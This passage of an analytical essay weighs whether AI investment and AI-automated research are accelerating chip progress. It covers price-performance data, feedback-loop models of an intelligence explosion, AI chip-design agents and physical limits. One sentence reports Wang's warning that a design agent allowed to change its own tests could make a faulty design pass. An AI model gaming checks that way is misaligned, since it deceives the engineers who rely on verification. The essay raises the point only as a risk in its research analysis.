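If the boom had already made chip research faster, new generations might be arriving more often. The table compares the intervals between generations before and after the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The dates for the H100 and B200 are those of the first sales in Epoch AI's data. The other dates come from the companies' announcements of shipments or volume production.

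| | Before the boom | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia accelerators | V100 to A100, 3 years; A100 to H100, 2¼ years | H100 to B200, 2¼ years; B200 to Rubin, just under 2 years |
| TSMC processes | 7 nm to 5 nm, 2 years; 5 nm to 3 nm, 2¾ years | 3 nm to 2 nm, 3 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | HBM2 to HBM2E, about 4 years; HBM2E to HBM3, 2 years | HBM3 to HBM3E, 1¾ years; HBM3E to HBM4, 2 years |

New accelerators are arriving slightly faster, new generations of high-bandwidth memory at about the pace they had reached before the boom, and new manufacturing processes more slowly. Nvidia keeps to its stated yearly schedule by selling an upgraded version of each chip between new designs. The GB300 of 2025, for example, is a Blackwell chip with more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

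The density gains from new processes have also become smaller. SemiAnalysis expected most chips to gain about 30% in density at 3 nm, and a typical mix of circuits gains about 15% at 2 nm. Over the intervals in the table, these gains average about 10% a year at 3 nm and 5% at 2 nm. TSMC's research budget grew by nearly 15% a year throughout. The gains might have been even smaller without that growth, but even with the extra money, progress has not accelerated in the part of the industry where it is hardest.

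### What a dollar buys

Price-performance has risen quickly since 2022. The table lists several measurements, each converted to yearly growth, to help show whether it has risen faster than before.

| Measure of computing per dollar | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used in machine learning, 32-bit numbers | 2010–2023 | 39% |
| Graphics processors in general, 32-bit numbers | 2006–2021 | 32% |
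| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–early 2025 | 32% |
| Nvidia P100 to H100 | 2016–2022 | 50% |
| Nvidia H100 to GB300 | 2022–2025 | 47% |
| All AI accelerators sold | 2023–2025 | 49% |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The supercomputer figure follows from Pilz and colleagues' finding that performance grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. The last three rows use Epoch AI's newer method.

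The gap between the 49% and the older figures of 32% to 39% is weak evidence that the boom has sped up progress, because the figures measure different things. The first two rows count only 32-bit calculations, which leaves out the circuits that Nvidia and others added for AI. The supercomputer row counts 16-bit calculations, but it covers only the leading machines and includes two years of the boom. Nvidia's chips, measured in the same way throughout, improved at nearly the same rate before and after 2022. The estimates are also uncertain, with ranges of 27% to 54% for the first row and 36% to 66% for the last. Epoch AI judges that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s and that Blackwell continues the pattern.

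Some of the recent gain is unlikely to recur. The newer method multiplies a chip's calculations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many calculations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The GB300 is an exception because its ratings in the data match its 4-bit speed, which is 50% higher than that of the GB200, an earlier version of Blackwell, while its 8-bit speed is no higher. If the GB300 is rated by its 8-bit speed instead, the improvement in value from 2024 to 2025 shrinks from 91% to 68%, and growth from the first quarter of 2023 to the last of 2025 falls from 40% a year to 31%. (The 40% is lower than the 49% in the table because it compares only the first and last quarters instead of fitting a line through all twelve.) An AI developer who can use 4-bit numbers gets the full benefit, but chip designers can't repeat the step many more times.

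Pricing explains much of what remains. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and has 80 billion transistors. A Blackwell chip costs around $35,000 and has 208 billion, made with a process from the same family. At the same precision it does about 2.5 times as many calculations, so each transistor does roughly as much as before. Smaller transistors and better circuits therefore contributed little, though Nvidia's engineers made a real advance by finding a way to join two large pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip. Buyers got more than twice the silicon for about a sixth more money, partly because the H100's price had been so far above what it cost to make. Nvidia can't cut the price of its silicon that much every two years.

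Export rules also affected the average. In 2024 Nvidia sold large numbers of the H20, a weakened chip for China that offers less than a third of the H100's computing per dollar. By the end of 2025 the H20 had almost disappeared from the figures. Excluding the H20 reduces the improvement between mid-2024 and the end of 2025 from 2.4-fold to 2.2-fold.

Lower precision had already brought AI much larger gains before the boom. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the average gain over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip was about eightfold with 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits, 13-fold with 8-bit numbers and 18-fold with 4-bit numbers. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of ordinary progress at the time. The later steps brought much smaller gains of 1.6-fold from 16 to 8 bits and 1.4-fold from 8 to 4.

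### Energy, memory and useful work

Gains in energy efficiency are more likely to last because they depend less on prices, but they have not accelerated either. Before the boom, the 32-bit performance per watt of machine-learning chips doubled about every three years, a gain of 26% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a higher rate, 40% a year, for leading chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the 40% figure but gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year.

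The chips fit the lower figure. An H100 does about 1.8 times as much computing per watt as an A100, and a B200 does about three times as much as an A100, which makes the B200 about 1.65 times as efficient as the H100. Each step took about two and a quarter years, so computing per watt grew 30% a year from the A100 to the H100, before the boom, and 25% a year from the H100 to the B200, after it.

The clearest change is in memory. An accelerator often has to wait for data, so its useful speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read in a second. According to Epoch AI, the bandwidth of machine-learning chips doubled only about every four years up to 2023, much more slowly than their calculation speed. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second and Blackwell reads 8. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that Rubin would read 22. On those figures, bandwidth has doubled about every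 year and a half since 2022.

Part of this increase comes from putting eight stacks of memory on each chip instead of five. But the bandwidth of each stack has also quadrupled in four years, after tripling in the five years before. The HBM4 standard provides for about 2 terabytes a second per stack, and Rubin needs about 2.75, so suppliers had to exceed the standard for a large customer. The acceleration argument predicts this pattern. The gain does not yet amount to better price-performance, because memory prices rose so steeply in 2026 that a dollar may buy less bandwidth than before.

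Faster memory may be one reason chips are improving more in practice than in peak speed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculations had grown 2.6-fold. Useful work per calculation therefore rose by almost 80%. Nobody has a comparable figure for the years before the boom, so it's unclear whether practical performance is improving faster than it used to.

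### When research paid for by the boom would show

By the end of 2026, hardware progress had not clearly sped up. Price-performance was rising at about its earlier rate, or a little more slowly if the 4-bit gain is excluded. This is evidence against any claim that AI money speeds up chip progress immediately, but it is weaker evidence about the long run, because research begun after ChatGPT has had little time to reach the market.

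A new accelerator usually takes three or four years from the first plans to volume sales. Nvidia's engineers must have settled much of Blackwell's design before the boom, so Rubin is the first generation that the extra money could have shaped from an early stage. TSMC announced in 2019 that it had started research on 2 nm, and volume production began at the end of 2025. A process begun in 2023 on the same schedule would reach volume production in 2029. Fabs then have to produce it in quantity. *GATE* cites a study by VerWey of 635 fab projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average from the start of construction to production, depending on the region.

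The data are also too noisy to reveal a modest effect. If AI had raised research 20% above its earlier path in time to affect the chips on sale, progress would be about 8% faster with λ at 0.4. Growth of 45% a year would become 49%, and Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% includes both rates. Since accelerators improve in jumps about every two years, it would take several more generations to tell the two rates apart.

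Rubin is an early test of whether hardware progress is speeding up. According to Nvidia's announced figures, its 4-bit training speed is about 2.3 times that of a GB300, which went on sale about a year and a half earlier. To keep up with growth of 49% a year in performance per dollar, Rubin can cost at most about a quarter more than a GB300. A lower price would put it above the trend, though buyers would again have to work out how much of the difference came from Nvidia's profit margin.

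TSMC and Nvidia had far more money in 2025 than in 2022, but they did not plan to bring out new generations sooner. In 2025, after two years of the boom, TSMC scheduled A14, its next full process generation after 2 nm, for 2028, and Nvidia scheduled Feynman, the successor to Rubin, for the same year. Those dates would put two and a half to three years between process generations and about two years between accelerators, much the same as before. The companies may still get more out of each generation, or move faster if AI takes over part of the design work.

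## Whether AI can make chip research cheaper, and where physics sets the limit

AI can lower the cost of chip research as well as raise the demand for chips. If AI does an engineer's work for less than an engineer's pay, the next doubling of price-performance costs less, and companies may be able to afford it even if their sales don't grow.

Because research costs rise slowly, a single saving can offset years of increases. Suppose AI does half of all chip research at a fifth of the price, so that the total cost falls by 40%. If each doubling costs 14% more than the last, the cost returns to its old level after about four doublings, or eight years at two years per doubling. It then keeps rising as before, unless AI has become better or cheaper in the meantime. Better chips would help AI improve in both ways, which creates a feedback loop.

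### How the loop works

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has examined this loop most closely. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe it in four steps:

1. AI does the thinking part of research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.
2. The companies use the results to make chips that calculate more, without building more factories.
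3. AI developers use the new chips to run more copies of their AI and to train better versions.
4. The additional AI labour goes into chip research.

In each round, factories can start making a new circuit design within weeks, but they take months to adopt a new manufacturing technique. They then need time to produce enough of the new chips to matter. Based on the growth of Nvidia's sales, Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which would shorten this to about eight months.

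Whether the loop speeds up by itself depends on r, the number of times performance doubles when total research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and companies spend a fixed sum each year on the computing it needs. Each doubling of price-performance then doubles the amount of research they get for that sum. If the next doubling needs only 14% more research than the last, it arrives sooner. The loop keeps accelerating as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, which is the same as saying that r is above 1. In the research model, S becomes proportional to A, so

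growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

and growth rises with A whenever λ is larger than β. The historical figures pass this test easily, since even *GATE*'s default settings put the extra cost of each doubling at 46%, far below 100%.

Research also needs test wafers, machines and materials, which AI can't supply by thinking. A companion paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), assumes that thinking makes up 60% of what goes into hardware research. If everything else stays fixed, doubling the AI labour gives only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much research. The condition therefore becomes 0.6 × r > 1. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff put r at about 5, so the adjusted value is about 3. The same adjustment cuts *GATE*'s 1.8 to 1.1, which barely meets the condition. The 1.8 is low because Epoch AI applied a discount for scarce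 research labour, which makes little sense for software that developers can copy.

Davidson and colleagues then double r to 6, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, and lower it to 4, because they expect easy improvements to run out. They give a very rough 65% chance that the chip loop would accelerate on its own, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

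When r is above 1, how fast progress accelerates depends on λ, the duplication exponent. The table sets r to 5 and assumes the first doubling after AI takes over lasts two years. Without acceleration, five doublings would take ten years.

| λ | Five doublings if AI supplies all the research | Five doublings if AI supplies 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.4 | 6.7 years | 8.1 years |
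| 0.14 | 8.6 years | 9.3 years |

With λ at 0.14, the loop meets the condition for acceleration and still saves little more than a year in ten.

The loop also requires AI to do a large enough share of the work, at least a fifth if r is 5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier, which set off a feedback loop in photocopier research that faded almost immediately. Copying documents was presumably a tiny part of the engineers' work, so doing it faster hardly mattered.

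### Why the loop would not run to infinity

In some early models of the loop, computing speed becomes infinite within a few years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains one that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips they improve, each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months, so the total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Hans Moravec later found that computing speed need not improve exponentially for this to happen.

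These models leave out the rising difficulty of research. Including it, with r at 5 and λ at 1, lengthens the four years to 4.7, but growth still reaches infinity. According to Ord, the more serious omission is the time each round of the loop takes. Growth can reach infinity at a fixed date only if that time shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least, say, six months, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a limited amount.

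Ord shows that growth could still be faster than exponential with such a floor, if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. But the floor for chips is high, because each test wafer takes about three months. AI developers can test some changes to their software in a day, which gives them a reason to use AI to improve software first.

### What AI can do in chip research so far

AI has advanced fastest at designing circuits. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, December 2025) describes two simple processors that AI designed with guidance from engineers, especially in finding faults. By then, the start-up Verkor had an AI agent that could build a simple processor in 12 hours. *Design Conductor* (2026) describes that processor, which can run the Linux operating system.

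Verkor's next version did a much larger job. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, gave it about a page of instructions and a research paper on compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory. In about 80 hours, without human help, it planned, designed, tested and laid out an accelerator for that method, with 5,129 arithmetic units.

Krishna and colleagues compare this with an advanced commercial chip, which they estimate takes over $400 million and 18 to 36 months of work by hundreds of people. The two jobs are very different. Verkor's agent laid out its design to run on a reprogrammable chip, and no foundry has manufactured it as a separate chip. In TSMC's 16 nm process it would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimetres, whereas a large AI accelerator uses well over a thousand. The agent was also instructed to leave out error handling, which a commercial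 product would need.

Checking is harder to speed up than designing. For a single circuit that adds and subtracts, the agent wrote 918,000 test cases and spent most of its effort on them. It could test the accelerator only on short texts, because it had too few computers for the simulation. Krishna and colleagues explain that thorough checks matter because a company can't fix a finished chip with a software update, and a new set of masks for a 2 nm chip costs more than $30 million.

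*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) reports similar work on analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals and have long been hard to automate. A person set the specification, and one AI agent supervised another. For a converter based on an existing design, the agent spent 4.2 hours on the circuit diagram, and the paper lists 18.9 hours for final checks. For a clock circuit that the agent designed from a written specification alone, the figures are 33.7 and 52.4 hours.

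None of these projects measures what a chip company saves. Synopsys, which sells design software, reports that AI made one workflow up to 50 times as fast. But Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, points out that this covers only the steps from a specification to checked circuit code, and that it doesn't shorten the time needed to deliver a chip by as much. There is also no public record of how quickly companies complete comparable projects, so outsiders can't work out the total saving.

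Wang expects checking designs to become the bottleneck. An agent can propose more designs than engineers and simulators can examine, and if it is also allowed to change the tests, it can make a faulty design pass. Checking was a weak point before agents arrived. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects worked at the first attempt, and 75% ran late.

AI has further to go in developing manufacturing processes. Davidson and colleagues give three reasons to expect this work to come later. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their juniors and never enters AI training data. The tasks are also more varied than in software. And engineers have to make wafers to find out whether a process change worked. AI could choose better experiments and replace some with simulations, but the rest would still take months.

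This order of progress affects the cost of a doubling. Most of the research that Nvidia's revenue pays for is the company's own work on design, networking and software, which AI can help with soonest. Most of the gain from the P100 to the GB300 also came from getting more performance out of each transistor. Cheaper design could therefore improve price-performance a good deal, though it would do much less to lower the cost of each transistor.

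### Computers have helped engineers before

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson criticised the writer Vernor Vinge's prediction that machines smarter than people would transform the world very quickly. Hanson pointed out that computers had in effect been making engineers much smarter for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the design tasks got harder at the same time. He also argued that doing the same work faster brings a one-time gain, not permanently faster growth.

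His first point should lower the estimate of r, because Bloom and colleagues' count of researchers doesn't account for better computers making each one more productive. If tools made engineers 5% more productive every year, effective research grew by 11.8% a year instead of 6.8%, and r is 3 instead of 5. For r to be 1, productivity would have had to grow by 28% a year. An engineer in 2014 would then have been as productive as more than 180,000 engineers in 1971, which is implausible.

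Engineers' computers improved by roughly that factor, but they did only part of the work, and people did the rest at about the same speed as before. If computing accounted for a tenth of research, 35% annual growth in computing would have added only 3.5% a year to the total. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) draws this contrast, accepting that computers helped to sustain Moore's law for decades but predicting that AI's effect will be "far more direct". On this view, Hanson's observation describes a loop in which machines did a small share of the work. It is weak evidence about a loop in which they do most of it, though it is a fair reason to doubt that design software alone will change the trend.

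Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that AI could improve itself very rapidly, debated these questions with Hanson. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law kept the same pace even after computers had far surpassed human brains. Kurzweil suggested that the research might get harder as fast as the machines got smarter. Yudkowsky found this implausible because the difficulty would have to start rising much more steeply just when AI took over the research.

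He asks the reader to imagine minds that think a million times as fast as people, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds. He argues that it would be strange if they still needed two years to design the next generation of chips. This is persuasive about design, but making a test wafer would still take three months, during which such a mind could do 250,000 years of thinking. More thought can reduce the number of wafers needed, but nobody knows by how much.

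Hanson's second point holds for a single improvement, such as the 40% saving at the start of this section, but not for the full loop, in which every generation of chips improves the researchers again.

### Falling research productivity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses Moore's law as evidence against rapid self-improvement in general. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not reverse the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researchers.

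Thorstad is right about where the difficulty lies, but the models already allow for it. The research model represents it as β, and Thorstad himself notes that some forecasts of explosive growth include falling productivity. The outcome depends on whether the research needed grows faster than the supply of researchers. The research needed grew 18-fold while transistor density doubled more than twenty times, increasing about three-million-fold. If researchers had run on chips and multiplied at anything like that rate, their numbers would have grown far more than the research needed.

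Two of his other arguments are harder to answer, and one of them is about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Suppose a new accelerator takes 36 months to develop, with 24 spent on design and checking and 12 on test chips, corrections and starting production. If AI makes design and checking four times as fast, the total falls to 18 months. Even if AI did that work instantly, the total would still be 12 months. The 60% assumption in the Forethought model is more optimistic because it sets no limit on how far extra thinking can make up for a lack of wafers.

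Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar tasks. This counts against Davidson and colleagues' decision to double r because better chips allow more capable AI, but it doesn't affect the part of the loop that relies on running more copies of the same AI. Without the doubling, but with their later reduction of a third, r would be 2 instead of 4, and the loop would still accelerate, with less room for error.

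Yudkowsky also describes a way the trend could end that is unrelated to research costs. In this scenario, which he considers unlikely, faster chips accomplish little more than the previous generation did, so Intel has no economic reason to build new factories.

### How small a transistor can be

Process names such as "2 nm" no longer describe any real dimension, so they make the limit look closer than it is. One limit is that smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and at some size random heat energy can flip them. Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that this happens when the gate, the part that controls the current, is 4 to 5 nm long. Other materials might allow shorter gates. A Chinese team has made a single transistor with a 0.34 nm gate, but a chip needs billions of them.

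Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nm, about the width of three silicon atoms.

The light used for printing sets another limit. It can't easily produce details smaller than about half its wavelength, which for EUV light is just under 7 nm. In 2023, Constantin reported a forecast that lithography would reach its limit around 2029. The industry has since slowed down, so it will reach the limit later. According to the forum post *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, the industry's roadmap once scheduled lines 8 nm wide for 2028, but now schedules them for 2033 and 7 nm lines for 2034. The author can't tell whether the delay means shrinking has stalled or engineers keep finding easier improvements.

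### How little energy a calculation can use

The limit on energy matters more for price-performance in the long run. If a Blackwell chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,000 a year, compared with the $9,200 a year needed to recover the chip's price. If the hardware became ten times cheaper without using less power, electricity would be more than half of the total cost, and further cuts in chip prices would achieve little.

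Physics sets a minimum for computers that erase information as they work, as all ordinary ones do. This is Landauer's limit:

energy to erase one bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees on that scale, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. The best chips do about 10¹³ per joule, so they could improve about three-millionfold, or between 21 and 22 doublings.

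Today's transistors will stop far short of Landauer's limit because they need enough voltage to switch reliably and use energy to charge the wires between them. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that they could become about 200 times as efficient as they are now, which is between seven and eight doublings. If efficiency kept improving at the recent pace of 25% to 40% a year, it would reach that level in 16 to 24 years and Landauer's limit in 44 to 67.

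### Routes past the limits

Stacking is the closest to ordinary practice. If designers can't fit more transistors side by side, they can put them in layers. Constantin reports that two-layer processors released in 2021 gained 40% in density, and that stacking the two types of transistor in each switch could double density. She also reports that Intel hoped for a tenfold gain by 2030. Stacking improves cost less than density, because the factory has to make each additional layer. It also concentrates the heat of several layers in one place, which is a particular problem for memory, which loses data faster when hot.

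Specialised designs get more from each transistor. In 2023 Constantin put the remaining gain at up to tenfold, and chips have used some of that since. AI that designs chips could make the most difference here. *Design Conductor* notes that many possible chips would sell too few copies to repay their design cost. Verkor's accelerator, for example, is built for a single compression method that cuts memory use by a factor of 4.3. Even if AI made design nearly free, the cost of masks would limit how many such designs are made. At 2 nm, masks would add at least $300 to the cost of each chip in a run of 100,000, which would be practical only for an expensive accelerator.

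Other kinds of switch promise the largest gains and are the least certain. Constantin gives a range of five to a thousand times, and thinks they may never arrive. The main candidates each have a serious drawback:

- Optical switches can work a thousand times as fast as transistors in the laboratory, but the channels that carry the light are hundreds of nanometres wide. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* still rates them the most promising, because one channel can carry many signals at once.
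- Memristors, whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them, can be as small as 1 nm, but nobody has shown that they can replace transistors in mass production.
- Superconducting circuits need extreme cold and have larger parts than ordinary chips.
- Quantum computers help with only a few kinds of problem.
- Reversible computers avoid erasing information, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to them. They would be most useful in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove.

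### Whether money or physics stops progress first

If sales keep growing fast enough to pay for research, physical limits will probably stop progress in the present technology before the cost of research does. Spending on chip research could keep rising for another 34 to 63 years before it reached 1% of world output, whereas the 200-fold gain in efficiency would run out in the 2040s. Using AI to do the research would bring that date forward. With r at 5 and λ at 0.4, having AI do all the research would cut the time needed for seven or eight doublings of efficiency from 20 years to about 11.

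If AI sales level off within the next ten years, a lack of money is likely to slow chip progress gradually, long before transistors reach their physical limits. Cheap AI labour would reduce the slowdown, since the same budget would buy more research.

A shortage of skilled people could also slow the industry even when money is plentiful. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a lack of trained staff is likely to limit how many AI chips the world can make by 2034, though they still expect a large expansion. AI could relieve the shortage of designers sooner than the shortage of people who build and run factories.

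The financial and physical limits are also more closely linked than these dates suggest, because costs rise before engineers reach a physical limit. Each further reduction in size needs more exposures, new materials and more precise machines. Transistors at 2 nm are still several times larger than the physical minimum, but by IBS's figures each one already costs about 30% more than at 3 nm. Shrinking may therefore end because it is no longer worth the cost, while stacking and better designs keep improving price-performance for some years more.

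Companies would find it harder to justify investing in a replacement for the silicon transistor. EUV took decades to develop, though it improved only one step in an existing process, and profits that far away are worth little to a company today. Unless AI greatly shortens the work, governments would probably have to pay for the early years of research, as they did for EUV.
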